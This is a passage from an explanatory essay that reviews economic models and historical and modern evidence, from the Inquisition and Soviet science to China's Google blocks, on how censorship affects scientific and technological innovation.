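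Several of the model's assumptions affect how well it applies to a country like China. It assumes that censors block only threatening discoveries, but the Great Firewall has accidentally blocked thousands of harmless sites, so the model understates the economic harm of censorship. It also assumes that threatening discoveries are worth as much to the economy as harmless ones, which probably overstates the harm, since modern censors mostly want to hide political news and criticism. The assumption that control grows more expensive is doubtful too. Karpa and colleagues point out that AI is making censorship cheaper and harder to notice, so a modern state might never reach the point where it is no longer worth the money.

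Bénabou and colleagues also compare religious belief with patents across countries. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people who call themselves religious is associated with about 21% fewer patents per person, after adjustments for income, education and several other factors. They don't claim that religion causes the difference, and they find no significant relationship in countries that are or were Communist. Religious belief is also a poor measure of censorship, so the data give little support to the model's account of the effects of blocking.

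### Working under observation

Another argument concerns people's motivation to be creative. Karpa and colleagues cite the psychologist Teresa Amabile, who compares a problem to a maze with one entrance and many exits. Someone who enjoys the maze will try odd paths and perhaps find an elegant way out, while someone who is worried about being judged or is thinking about a prize takes the quickest exit.

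Experiments suggest that being watched can reduce motivation, but the effect depends on why people think they are being watched. In a 1993 study, Enzle and Anderson found that people lost motivation when an observer meant to evaluate them or check that they followed rules. They lost even more when nobody stated this purpose but they suspected it. People who believed the observer was there to help became more motivated.

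These findings bear on censorship too, because fear keeps people quiet only if they think someone may be watching. People at Chinese universities have good reason to think so. Karpa and colleagues describe cameras in classrooms and apps that let students report their professors in real time, with penalties including pay cuts and dismissal. A professor watched this way may well choose a safe research topic.

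Findings from psychology experiments are hard to extend to a whole country. Surveys have found that many Chinese people accept or even approve of digital surveillance, and the experiments imply that people who see surveillance as helpful will suffer less from it. Researchers in open societies also face tight deadlines and evaluations, which can harm creativity in the same way.

Karpa and colleagues predict that close monitoring will produce more research but less original research. That matches publication counts from around 2020, when China led in the number of AI papers but not in leading journals. But a research system that had grown very fast might show the same pattern without any surveillance. Karpa and colleagues also say that nobody had tested their hypothesis comprehensively.

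### Trading ideas for data

Karpa and colleagues weigh these losses against the data that surveillance produces. Like Roberts, they call censorship a tax on information, and sometimes it has been almost a literal one. In 2013 Peking University charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the domestic internet and $14.50 for unlimited access to the whole web. Karpa and colleagues conclude that the balance depends on what AI research needs most. They expect the United States to keep its lead if progress requires another breakthrough as big as deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies modern AI. If progress mostly requires more data for existing methods, China could overtake the United States.

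They don't put numbers on this trade-off, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose that research output depends on ideas and data according to

output = ideas^0.6 × data^0.2,

with everything else held constant. The exponents mean that a 1% increase in ideas raises output by about 0.6%, while a 1% increase in data raises it by about 0.2%. If censorship costs a country 10% of its ideas, the amount of data it needs to get back to the same output is

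(1/0.9)^(0.6/0.2) = (1/0.9)^3 ≈ 1.37

times what it had before. It needs about 37% more usable data just to break even. If the exponents were the other way around, it would need only about 4% more.

| Loss of ideas | Extra data needed if ideas matter more (0.6 and 0.2) | If they matter equally (0.4 and 0.4) | If data matter more (0.2 and 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 11% | 4% |
| 20% | 95% | 25% | 8% |
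| 30% | 192% | 43% | 13% |

Censorship may also slow the growth of ideas. With the original exponents, if it lowers the annual growth rate by one percentage point, the country's usable data must grow three percentage points faster to compensate. The country would need twice as much data as it otherwise would after about 23 years, and four times as much after 46.

The data must also suit the technology. Karpa and colleagues report that Chinese government data mostly benefited surveillance technology. In self-driving cars, speech recognition and robotics, the available data were often worse than in the United States or Europe. Local officials had nothing to gain by sharing their data and feared that doing so would get them into trouble. Political control therefore limited the supply of data as well as ideas, which makes it harder for data to compensate for a lack of ideas.

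### What political censorship leaves alone

Jennifer Lind replies that a clever government can control speech selectively. In the terms of *Forbidden Fruits*, it can keep p, the share of discoveries that it blocks, very small. Few results in mathematics or engineering embarrass the Communist Party. If p were 2%, a country's technology would improve by 1.96% a year instead of 2%, and after a century it would be only about 4% behind. Directly banning discoveries is therefore unlikely to harm modern Chinese technology much.

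If censorship does serious damage, it must do so mostly through side effects. The Firewall blocks programming tools along with newspapers, and slows connections to the sites it leaves open. People avoid topics that might become sensitive, and officials hide bad news. A government might also find it hard to stay selective. Merton argues that authorities often oppose science because they vaguely fear that skepticism threatens the existing distribution of power, not because they object to a particular discovery.

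But Merton also thought that undemocratic societies can do science. Louis XIV's government founded the French Academy of Sciences, and Peter the Great founded the one in St. Petersburg. Merton thought it was better to ask how much a society's scientists achieve compared with what they could achieve.

Open societies keep many secrets too. Merton quotes an American court ruling of 1897 that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public, and says that treating technology as private property is incompatible with the norms of science. Patents give people a reason to invent, so the benefits of this kind of secrecy may partly offset its harm. Open societies also sometimes obstruct research for ideological reasons. President George W. Bush severely restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, on explicitly religious grounds, and President Obama lifted the restrictions eight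 years later. Scientists and journalists could criticize the policy publicly, which presumably helped to end it.

Political censorship and technical secrecy don't always go together. DeepSeek works under Chinese censorship, yet it released the weights of its R1 model. Access to technical work may matter more to engineers than the freedom to criticize the president. A country that censors politics but shares its engineering could innovate more than the theory of open societies implies.

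### Catching up and leading

A country that allows little open criticism at home can also benefit from criticism elsewhere by importing ideas. A technology works for anyone who learns how to use it. Merton points out that a Nazi decree could not invalidate the Haber process, the method of making ammonia invented by the German Jewish chemist Fritz Haber. A country that is behind can therefore learn from work that scientists elsewhere have already tested and corrected.

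Another invented example shows what this does to growth. Suppose that the technological frontier advances by 2% a year. A censoring country's own inventions improve its technology by only 1% a year, but it also copies from the leaders. If G is the gap, measured as the natural logarithm of the frontier level divided by the country's own level, let copying add 5% of G each year. A country at a third of the frontier level has a gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.1, so it grows at about 1% + 5.5% = 6.5% a year, more than three times as fast as the leader. As it catches up, there is less left to copy. The gap stops shrinking when

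1% + 5% × G = 2%, or G = 0.2,

which leaves the country about 18% below the frontier.

Without censorship, the country's own inventions in this example would also add 2% a year, and it would eventually close the gap completely. Censorship slows the country noticeably only when it has nearly caught up, because while it is far behind, the lost percentage point is small compared with the gains from copying.

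Censorship can also slow copying. If the country closes only 2.5% of the gap each year, it gets stuck about 33% below the frontier. Reading foreign papers may not prevent this. Polanyi thought that nobody can fully write down the methods of research and that scientists have to learn them by working with a master. A censoring state that sends students abroad and welcomes foreign researchers can therefore copy much faster than one that only downloads foreign papers.

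A country at the technological frontier has nobody to copy. It has to find its own mistakes and decide which untested ideas to pursue, so it depends much more on critics and on people willing to try unusual approaches than a country that is still catching up. If a censoring country reaches the frontier anyway, perhaps through heavy spending, the theory predicts that its progress will slow and that open countries with similar resources will overtake it. This can happen in one field and not another, since a country can lead in batteries and lag in aircraft engines.

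The theory predicts fast growth while a country is far behind, so China's rapid progress at that stage is not evidence against it. The fields that China already leads are a better test. If China stays ahead in them for decades without outspending its rivals, and keeps producing the new approaches that others copy, that will be strong evidence against the theory.

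## Historical and cross-country studies

If censorship slows progress by a small amount each year, the damage should be easiest to see in records that cover several generations. Between the 16th and 19th centuries, the Catholic Church and the emperors of China punished people for what they wrote. Economists have compared the places where this happened most with those where it happened least. A few of their studies count scientists or scientific books, and the others measure book production, schooling, trust or income, but none measures technology directly.

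### Forbidden books

Venice was one of Europe's largest printing centers in the 16th century, and until 1547 its government mostly ignored the pope's requests for censorship. That year, Henry VIII of England died and the Holy Roman Emperor defeated a league of Protestant princes, which left Venice short of allies. To please Rome, the city created a new authority to deal with heresy. Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2021) used this change as a natural experiment in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*. For each of 27 publishers, they calculated the share of its earlier books that later appeared on an index, a list of forbidden books. After Pope Paul IV issued the first index that Venice widely enforced, in 1559, publishers with a higher share of forbidden books produced about 50% fewer editions relative to the others.

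This figure overstates the loss to Venice, because some publishers gained from their rivals' trouble. Comino and his co-authors added German and Swiss publishers to the comparison and found that half of the gap came from a decline among the exposed firms and half from growth among the less exposed ones. If the two groups were about the same size, the total number of books hardly changed.

The exposed firms did change the kinds of books they printed, cutting back most on literature in Italian and its dialects. They also became less willing to print contemporary authors, even those not on any index. Chinese internet companies are similarly cautious with borderline posts.

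Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, studied indexes of banned books across Catholic Europe, using a catalog of all known books printed there up to 1650. The University of Paris issued its first index in 1544. Before then, the chance that a city within 500 km printed a given author from the list in a given decade was 2.3%. The index lowered that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to authors who were not on the list. The Spanish index had almost no effect. Becker and his co-authors attribute this to the Spanish Inquisition, a court that had prosecuted heretics since 1478, which meant that printers in Spain already avoided dangerous authors. A modern study of a new censorship rule could likewise find no effect because people were already too afraid to publish what it bans.

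Becker and colleagues also traced where 3,670 notable people from German-speaking countries were born and died. Catholic cities that printed more forbidden books attracted more notable people, even when the total number of books printed was taken into account. There was no such link among Protestant cities. The link may exist because thinkers avoided censored cities, or because cities full of independent thinkers were more willing to print forbidden books. The results by occupation are more relevant to technology. The link was strongest for people in business and in the social sciences, a category that included religion, and close to zero for scientists who moved to a city or stayed there until they died.

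Becker and his co-authors conclude that cities defying the indexes also grew faster. But the formula in their paper subtracts the share of forbidden books after 1550 from the share before. Taken literally, this would mean the cities that complied grew faster. The formula may be a misprint, but the result is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

### Science in Catholic Europe

Around 1500, scholars in Italy published more than those in any other large part of Europe, but two centuries later they published much less than most. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, counted the works of university professors and members of learned academies, including later editions. The table gives the median number per published scholar.

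| Region | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–1679 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Spain and Portugal | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| France | 83 | 87 | 61 | 62 |
| Germany and Austria | 47 | 59 | 120 | 97 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |

Blasutto and de la Croix built a mathematical model to estimate how much of Italy's decline was due to censorship. Each author in the model looks through the previous generation's books, some conformist and some revolutionary, and builds on the best idea. When the Church removes some of the revolutionary books, the next generation finds fewer good revolutionary ideas, and more of its authors write conformist books. That leaves even fewer revolutionary books for the generation after.

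They estimate that the Church censored about 18% of revolutionary work. A calculation much simpler than theirs shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose that 52 of every 100 authors are revolutionary and that their number falls by 18% each generation, while the other 48 are unaffected. After five generations the number of revolutionary authors is

52 × 0.82^5 ≈ 19,

or about 29% of the total. The full model also gives 29% for 1680–1750.

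In Blasutto and de la Croix's model, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher without censorship, but only 12% higher if Italian incomes hadn't fallen. About half of the effect of censorship came from talented people moving into safe subjects, not from the loss of the books themselves. These estimates are only as reliable as the model, and they don't cover the effect on economic growth. Unlike most other studies, theirs separates censorship from the Inquisition. Censorship makes ideas unavailable to later readers even if nobody arrests the author.

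Book bans may do much less harm on their own than when people are also put on trial. In France, which never had much inquisitorial persecution, the Paris index greatly reduced the printing of forbidden authors, but scholars' output fell by only about a quarter between the first and last periods in the table. However, France also differed from Italy in many other ways.

Cox and Figueroa (2024) provide the most direct evidence on science in *The Cost of Orthodoxy*. They measured the share of books on science, medicine, mathematics and related subjects in eight European regions over 23 decades. The share averaged 4.8%, but when an inquisition was active it was 3.2 percentage points lower than otherwise expected, a drop equal to two-thirds of the average. The total number of scientific books also fell, so an increase in religious books can't fully explain the result. They found no clear effect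 on poetry, drama and other literature. This fits the history of Spain, which had a golden age in literature and painting but contributed very little to the Scientific Revolution.

Many historians doubt that the Inquisition caused this decline. They point out that it banned only a few specific scientific ideas, such as the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun, and that most of the scientists it tried received fairly mild punishments. They also argue that it lacked the means to enforce its book bans. Cox and Figueroa reply that the main damage came from fear. In 1559 the authorities discovered a circle of Protestants in Valladolid, Spain. They burned 14 people at the stake, made possession of a banned book punishable by death and forbade study at almost all foreign universities. Cox and Figueroa traced the careers of 411 Spanish authors and found that the share who worked closely with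 another scholar fell abruptly after this crackdown. The shares joining universities and taking up scientific occupations had been growing, but they also began to fall.

*The Counter-Reformation, Science, and Long-Term Growth* (Cabello, 2024) compared the number of notable scientists per person in Catholic and Protestant cities. The numbers followed similar trends until the Church began the Counter-Reformation, its campaign against Protestantism. They then fell sharply in Catholic cities, especially where the campaign was harshest. The Dutch-speaking Low Countries provide the most convincing comparison. They revolted against Spain in 1566, and the war happened to leave the north under Protestant control and the south under Spanish control. A large gap in science soon appeared between the two regions, which had shared a language and culture.

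Cabello finds that the result doesn't change after adjusting for several other explanations, including war, plague, economic decline and differences in literacy. However, the Counter-Reformation combined censorship with inquisitions, compulsory doctrine and limits on foreign study, and Cabello could not fully separate their effects. Modern China, by contrast, has sent large numbers of students abroad, and its censorship is mainly political, so the damage to science there should be smaller.

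The gap in science lasted for centuries but has now largely disappeared. Cabello argues that it lasted so long in large part because later governments revived the old controls. After the French Revolution, for example, Spain brought back its Inquisition to fight revolutionary ideas, and science collapsed there again. If Cabello is right, a country must stop censoring before it can recover from censorship.

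Cabello also found that strong Protestant authorities harmed science, although less than Catholic ones did. Protestants wanted to enforce their own doctrines but were too divided to do it well. Europe's political divisions may therefore have protected science as much as any belief in free expression did.

### Effects on towns and schools

The Spanish Inquisition ended in 1834, but the places where it was most active are still poorer. In *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021) collected records of 67,521 trials and measured how often the Inquisition prosecuted someone from each Spanish municipality. More than a quarter of the trials were for "heretical propositions," which included both theological writing and careless talk. The researchers estimated local incomes from satellite measurements of light at night, partly because tax records miss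 so much income.

Median income per person is about €19,450 in Spanish municipalities with no recorded Inquisition trials and under €18,000 in those where the Inquisition was most active. People in the more heavily persecuted places also have less education and trust one another less. Drelichman and his co-authors calculate that Spain's economy would be 4.1% larger today if the Inquisition had never existed.

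The Inquisition paid its expenses from fines and confiscated property, so it had good reason to prefer rich places to ones that were already poor. It was about five times as active in towns that had a hospital, a sign of wealth in the 16th century. Adjusting for hospitals reduces the estimated effect on income by about a third. Drelichman and colleagues accept that they can't strictly prove causation.

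Neighboring towns also tend to be alike, so 2,000 municipalities provide much less evidence than 2,000 unrelated places would. This can make a chance pattern look like a firm result, and Kelly found in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that the problem is severe in many studies of this type. Drelichman and his co-authors reply that the criticism is exaggerated. After a correction for the similarity between neighbors, their results for income and trust remain strong, but the one for education weakens.

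Even if the 4.1% is right, it doesn't measure what Spain lost in science, because it comes from comparing parts of Spain with each other. That comparison can't detect harm that affected the whole country equally. If fear of the Inquisition kept a physicist in Madrid from developing a new theory, towns with no trials lost the benefit too.

China also persecuted writers. The Manchus, who came from outside China, conquered it in the 17th century and founded the Qing dynasty. Its emperors distrusted the educated Chinese who ran their government, and they punished scholars for writing, or even appearing to think, anything disloyal. In *The Literary Inquisition*, Koyama and Xue (2015) studied 88 of these cases between 1660 and 1840 and found that after a case, fewer men from the victim's home region entered government through the imperial examinations.

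The harm later spread to ordinary people. Examination candidates often worked as teachers, so fewer candidates meant fewer schools. Koyama and Xue used the 1982 census to study people aged 80 or older, who were born near the end of the dynasty. Illiteracy among them was about 2.5 to 4 percentage points higher in prefectures that had experienced a literary inquisition. These prefectures also had more farm workers until the 1990s. A later version of the study, *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital* (Xue and Koyama, 2019), found that persecution reduced the number of local charities by 38% in an average prefecture and that people in persecuted prefectures still trust others less.

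In Roberts's terms, this was censorship by fear, and it affected many more people than it punished. Its effect on technology is less clear. The examinations tested knowledge of classical texts, and Koyama and Xue cite evidence that by the late 19th century a classical education earned people less than training in engineering or other Western subjects. They also note that some people who gave up on the examinations may have gone into business, which could have helped the economy. The rise in illiteracy is better evidence of harm, since people who can't read have trouble learning new techniques.

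### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union censored far more thoroughly than the Inquisition could, and its record in science was very uneven. Its worst failure was in genetics. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected the existence of genes and claimed that plants could pass on traits acquired from their surroundings. This appealed to Stalin, partly because Lysenko promised to improve harvests quickly. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, opposed Lysenko and died in prison in 1943. In 1948, with Stalin's approval, the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences condemned genetics. Many geneticists lost their jobs, and the field did not fully recover its official standing until after Nikita Khrushchev's fall in 1964. By then foreign scientists had discovered the structure of DNA and worked out much of the genetic code.

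Censorship did not make great scientific and technical achievements impossible in the Soviet Union. The country built an atomic bomb by 1949, launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person in space in 1961. Its mathematicians were among the best in the world.

The Soviet state gave its bomb and rocket programs enormous resources, and spies gave it the design of the first American plutonium bomb, so the programs' successes don't show that censorship helped. Repression also nearly destroyed some of the people these programs needed. Sergei Korolev, who later led the space program, was arrested in 1938 and spent time in a labor camp. The Soviet lead in space didn't last, since the United States landed people on the Moon in 1969 and the Soviet Union never did.

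Soviet genetics may have suffered more than nuclear physics because its mistakes took longer to become obvious. If physicists used a false theory, the bomb would not explode, and Stalin would learn of the failure. According to a well-known story, officials canceled a 1949 conference meant to condemn modern physics after physicists warned that the bomb depended on relativity and quantum mechanics. A false theory of plant breeding was easier to protect because harvests depend on the weather, local officials could exaggerate them, and Lysenko's supporters could blame failures on sabotage.

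Mathematics also needs little equipment, and most theorems have no political meaning. When one did, mathematicians ran into trouble too. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich invented a method for finding the best use of limited resources, now called linear programming. A planned economy should have benefited from it more than any other. But the prices it assigned to scarce resources seemed to contradict Marx's theory that value comes from labor, and Kantorovich could not publish his main book on its economic uses until 1959. By then, American researchers, who had developed similar methods independently in the 1940s, were using them widely.

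The Soviet attack on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, is often cited as another example of harm from censorship. It probably delayed Soviet computing by a few years, so it can't explain most of the country's lag in the field. In the early 1950s Soviet publications denounced cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience, but engineers were building advanced computers in the same years, and the government dropped its objections from 1955 onward. The Soviet Union fell much further behind in computing later, when cybernetics had official support. In the late 1960s its leaders decided to copy IBM's computers instead of relying on Soviet designs, which made it hard ever to get ahead.

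Censorship also kept out foreign work. Becker and his co-authors cite a study by Abramitzky and Sin, who found that book translations in Eastern Europe increased after Communism collapsed. The end of state-run publishing may explain some of the increase, but the increase fits the idea that Communist governments had restricted the flow of ideas from abroad.

### Comparisons between modern countries

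Modern statistics cover many more countries, though they usually measure democracy instead of censorship. Researchers use them to test what they call the Popper hypothesis, that democratic societies innovate more because people can criticize mistakes. Democracies do innovate more than autocracies on average, but Gao, Zang and colleagues found no support for the hypothesis when they tested whether innovation grows when a country becomes democratic. Their 2017 paper, *Does democracy cause innovation?*, is the best-known test of the hypothesis and uses data from around the world and several measures of innovation.

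This counts against the view that democracy produces a quick gain. But studies of democratization rely mainly on countries whose political system changed, such as South Korea and Poland in the 1980s. China and the United States didn't change in this way, so they provide little evidence about the effects of democratization. New democracies also face many other problems. Poland had to replace its entire economic system at the same time, which could easily hide any benefit of a free press for many years.

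Wang, Feng and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*. They studied patents and trademarks in 132 countries from 1980 to 2017 and found that democracy increases innovation. The disagreement shows how much these results depend on the data and statistical method.

Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, think that earlier studies conflict because they looked for a direct effect. In their analysis, democracy helps innovation mostly by improving how a society processes information, and much less by creating institutions that support markets. If so, a country could hold elections but gain little because its information is still poor, and an autocracy could avoid some of the harm to innovation by letting technical information circulate freely. This would help explain why Gao and colleagues found no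 effect of democracy itself.

Knutsen (2015), in *Why Democracies Outgrow Autocracies in the Long Run*, argues that dictators restrict civil liberties and the spread of information to stay in power, even when this makes them personally poorer, and that these restrictions slow technological progress and economic growth. Like the government in Bénabou's model, a dictator may know that censorship harms the economy and still choose it. The fact that many countries still censor is therefore not evidence that censorship helps their economies.

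These studies examine censorship more directly than comparisons of political systems do, but they still can't fully isolate its effect. Countries with little freedom of information usually also have weak courts and insecure property rights. Only a few strictly limit speech but otherwise have good institutions. Singapore is one, and it has been very successful in technology, but it is also small, rich and unusually open to foreign companies and workers. Nobody can tell from Singapore's record alone how much better or worse it would have done with a free press.

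The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. People may demand more freedom as they grow richer and better educated, so innovation may lead to openness as well as result from it. A government may also censor more because its economy is failing and it fears protests. Either would make censorship look more harmful than it is. But economic trouble can also lead a government to censor less. In the 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev loosened Soviet censorship partly because the economy was stagnating, and a simple comparison might blame openness for problems that came before it.

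Countries' policies are often connected, so adding more countries to a comparison strengthens the evidence less than it seems to. Moscow imposed similar systems on most of Eastern Europe, so counting Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria as three separate tests of censorship exaggerates the evidence. The historical studies have the same weakness. Among Cox and Figueroa's eight regions, the long periods of persecution were in Spain, Italy and the Southern Netherlands, which all took part in the same Catholic campaign and were partly under the same Spanish rulers.

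### Problems with patents and official figures

Most modern studies measure innovation by counting patents, which is convenient because governments publish the numbers. But in a simple count, a patent on a minor change to a bottle cap counts as much as one on a new cancer drug. Researchers can give more weight to patents that later patents cite, though citations take years to accumulate and inventors tend to cite work from their own country.

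Patent counts also leave out a lot of important technology. Companies keep some inventions secret, and armies rarely publish the designs of their best weapons. Soviet inventors usually received certificates instead of ordinary patents, and these gave the state control of their inventions. Patent counts would therefore have badly underestimated Soviet rocketry.

Patent counts probably overstate innovation in China, because local governments there have paid companies and universities to apply for patents, which encouraged applications for inventions of little value. Researchers who count Chinese applications could mistake the effect of these subsidies for evidence that censorship does no harm. Counting only inventions that their owners also patent abroad reduces this problem, because foreign applications cost more and the home government doesn't decide whether to grant them. But this method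 leaves out useful inventions by companies that sell only at home.

Wang and his co-authors also used trademarks, which are an even less direct measure of technology. A trademark protects a brand name or logo, and a company can register one without inventing anything.

Official economic figures cause a different problem. Censoring governments can exaggerate their growth more easily, since few people can safely contradict them. When they do, a study that calculates technological progress from reported growth understates the harm that censorship does. A study that counts patents and adjusts for reported income may overstate the harm, because the country looks richer than it is and so seems to have too few patents for its income.

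The historical studies don't depend on official growth figures, and local officials in Spain can't falsify satellite images of their towns at night. The studies also count old books, but the Inquisition burned banned ones, so some editions may be missing from modern library catalogs. That would make the output of censored regions look smaller than it was.

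## What Chinese research lost when Google was blocked

China's blocking of Google was a shorter episode than the Inquisition, and its effects are easier to isolate. Scientists and engineers lost a tool that most of them used. Several research teams have compared people who depended on Google with people who didn't, or with people who worked outside the Great Firewall. They found losses in patents, papers and exports, though some of their estimates are much more reliable than others.

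### Two blocks, four years apart

Google opened a censored search engine for mainland China in 2006. By the end of 2009 it had about 40% of the market, and its Chinese rival Baidu had nearly all the rest. Google then discovered a major cyberattack from China and learned that hackers had been breaking into the accounts of human rights activists. On January 12, 2010, Google said it was "no longer willing to continue censoring our results," in a statement reproduced in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chinese Official Calls Chinese Internet Open in Response to Google*.

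According to *Information accessibility and knowledge creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024), Google began sending mainland users to its Hong Kong site in March 2010, the Chinese government blocked that site a week later, and Google stopped the redirection on June 30. The second event came more abruptly. On June 1, 2014, every attempt to reach Google's search engine or related services from China produced an error, according to *Shadow of the great firewall* (Zheng and Wang, 2020).

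Google left China because of hacking and censorship, and the 2014 block came three days before the 25th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, a time of year when the authorities usually tighten control. Both events are useful as natural experiments because neither was a response to the state of Chinese science. If the government had blocked Google because research was already failing, a later decline would be weak evidence that the block had harmed research.

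Scientists expected losing Google to hurt their research. *A land without Google?* (Qiu, 2010) reported on a *Nature* survey of nearly 800 Chinese researchers, more than 80% of whom used Google's search engine to find papers. The Independent adds that 84% thought losing Google would "somewhat or significantly" hamper their research. The papers stayed online, so scientists who knew which journal to open could still read them. It was harder to find work they had never heard of. Baidu was a poor substitute, partly because it favored Chinese-language pages. When one research team searched for the number of an American patent, Google returned pages about the patent. Baidu treated it as a parcel tracking number in one search and as a sum of money to convert in another.

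Researchers analyze both events by difference-in-differences, which a small invented example can explain. Suppose that a group of researchers in Shanghai publishes 50 papers a year before a block and 54 after it, while a similar group in Taipei goes from 50 to 60. The estimated effect on Shanghai is

(54 − 50) − (60 − 50) = −6 papers a year.

Without the block, Shanghai would presumably have reached 60 as well, so it lost 10% of its potential output even though its actual output rose. But if Shanghai had been growing more slowly than Taipei all along and would have reached only 54, the block caused no loss, and if it would have reached 66, the loss was 12 rather than 6. Researchers therefore check that the two groups followed parallel trends before the event, although this can't guarantee that the trends would have stayed parallel.

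### Companies and inventors

*Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared Chinese firms that had cited foreign patents before Google left, which it counted as affected, with Chinese firms that had not. Because both groups were in China, a national policy change that affected all firms equally would not distort the result.

In one version of their analysis, Kong and colleagues use 4,146 yearly records of firms to compare the years after 2012 with those before. The affected firms filed roughly 29% fewer patents than the comparison predicts (a coefficient of −0.345 on the logarithm of patents plus one). By the same calculation, citations to their patents fell by about 38%, and the number of exploratory patents, which draw on knowledge new to the firm, fell by about 22%. Among independent inventors who had cited foreign patents, the chance of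 filing a successful application in a given year fell by 4.3 percentage points.

Part of this decline may have nothing to do with Google. Only firms that were already patenting could cite foreign patents, and firms selected for being active in one period often look less active in the next. But that bias should be similar across China, and Kong and colleagues found larger losses in regions where local web filters made foreign sites even harder to reach. The affected firms also began citing fewer foreign patents. We would expect both results if the firms were learning less about foreign technology.

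Zheng and Wang studied the effects of the 2014 block using patents that inventors in China filed in the United States. Using US filings probably excluded many of the low-value applications that inflate China's domestic patent counts. They matched these inventions with similar ones from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, inventors in China drew less on technologies and ideas far from those they already knew. The average economic value of their inventions fell by around 8%, or $57,000, relative to the comparison group.

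Zheng and Wang found a smaller effect on inventors with many collaborators and a larger one in fields close to basic science. Collaborators can partly replace a search engine because they can mention papers that an inventor would never have searched for.

### Economists

Hussinger and Palladini studied economists because economists need little equipment, so information is one of the main inputs to their work. They followed 1,141 economists at mainland universities and 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan from 2007 to 2017. After 2010, the mainland group's output, with credit for each paper divided among its authors, fell by 28% relative to the comparison group. Its citations fell by 30%. The average economist in the sample published less than a third of a paper a year on this measure, so the absolute loss was about 0.08 papers per person per year, along with about two citations.

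| Mainland economists | Change in papers | Change in citations |
|---|---|---|
| All | −28% | −30% |
| With foreign co-authors | −20% | −22% |
| Most-cited quarter | −39.5% | −37.5% |
| Least-cited quarter | −20% | No significant change |

About two-thirds of the economists in the mainland group had foreign co-authors, so the rest must have lost considerably more than 28%. Like Zheng and Wang's result on collaborators, this suggests that personal contacts made up for some of the lost access. The heavy losses among the most-cited economists are more worrying for China, because a small number of researchers produce most of the work that others build on.

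The timing of the decline is harder to explain, because it appears in the first year after Google left, and most papers published in 2011 were written earlier. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that authors took longer to make the final revisions reviewers requested. If so, some of the missing papers were only delayed. They also looked at economists who had published in leading journals, where review takes longer, and found no effect. That could support their explanation, but the test had only about 300 observations, and the lack of an effect is puzzling because this group probably included many of China's best economists.

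The sample was also unusual because Hussinger and Palladini kept only economists who had published both before and after 2010. That rule removed 39,508 authors, and further cuts left just over 2,000. It let them compare the same people over time, but it left out anyone who gave up research because of the block, which would make the loss look too small. It also left out everyone who started publishing later and never got used to Google, which may make the loss look too large for the profession as a whole.

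A fall of more than a quarter is therefore possible for established economists in the first few years, but that figure shouldn't be applied to all Chinese science. Hussinger and Palladini suspect that laboratory sciences could suffer even more, since their researchers also need news about equipment. They could also suffer less, because a chemist spends much of the week on experiments that don't require a search engine.

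### Other fields and markets

Sun, in *Damocles's Switchboard*, studied a much wider range of research. Sun checked records of whether the world's 100 most visited websites would load in China and found a wave of blocking that began around June 2014 and lasted, with a short break, until mid-2016. During that wave, the authorities blocked almost all of the sites tested. The inventors Zheng and Wang studied therefore lost access to much more than Google, which makes 2014 less useful for measuring Google's importance but more useful for measuring the Firewall's effect.

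Sun compared articles from 31 disciplines published between 2011 and 2020. Some disciplines rely on earlier literature much more than others, and Sun measured this reliance by references per page. After the 2014 wave, citations to Chinese papers in the more dependent disciplines fell by about 10% relative to citations to Chinese papers in other disciplines. Across all disciplines, citations to Chinese papers fell by about 22% relative to citations to American papers.

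The 10% figure is the more reliable of the two because it compares disciplines within China. China's research system was growing much faster than America's, and new universities and inexperienced authors could have lowered its average number of citations without any censorship. That growth explains less of a gap between Chinese disciplines. But comparing disciplines misses any harm that all of them suffered equally, so the total loss could be larger than 10%. The same wave of blocking raised the revenue of Chinese data-intensive firms by 26% relative to other Chinese firms.

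Google's exit also affected trade and finance. *Information accessibility and export quality* (Li, Ding and Jia, 2024) found that the quality of Chinese exports fell after 2010, again more so in regions with local filters. *Internet searching and stock price crash risk* (Xu, Xuan and Zheng, 2021) estimated that the risk of a sudden crash in share price rose by 19% for companies that investors had often looked up on Google. VoxChina's *Panda Games* reports that companies' disclosures about their foreign business also became more optimistic. Managers can exaggerate more when investors can't easily check their claims, so bad investments may last longer.

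### Easier access to laboratory mice

Karpa and colleagues cite a study of American genetics research to argue that less openness reduces innovation, although the study examined an increase in openness. Intellectual property restrictions had made certain genetically engineered mice costly for academics to use. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that lowered the cost for some types of mice but not others.

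*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked each type of mouse to the papers about it and compared how much research followed. Research on the newly accessible mice increased relative to research on the others, mainly because scientists explored a greater variety of questions. More newcomers also entered the field. The study did not find a drop in the creation of new mice, a drop that might have happened if scientists had needed strong property rights to make the effort worthwhile.

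Zheng and Wang found the reverse in China, where worse access led inventors to search more narrowly. Together the studies are good evidence that ease of access affects the variety of research as well as its quantity. They don't show that the harm from blocking a website is as large as the benefit from opening a mouse collection. Hussinger and Palladini point out that gains from new access tend to build up slowly, while a sudden loss interrupts work already in progress.

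### Ways around the block

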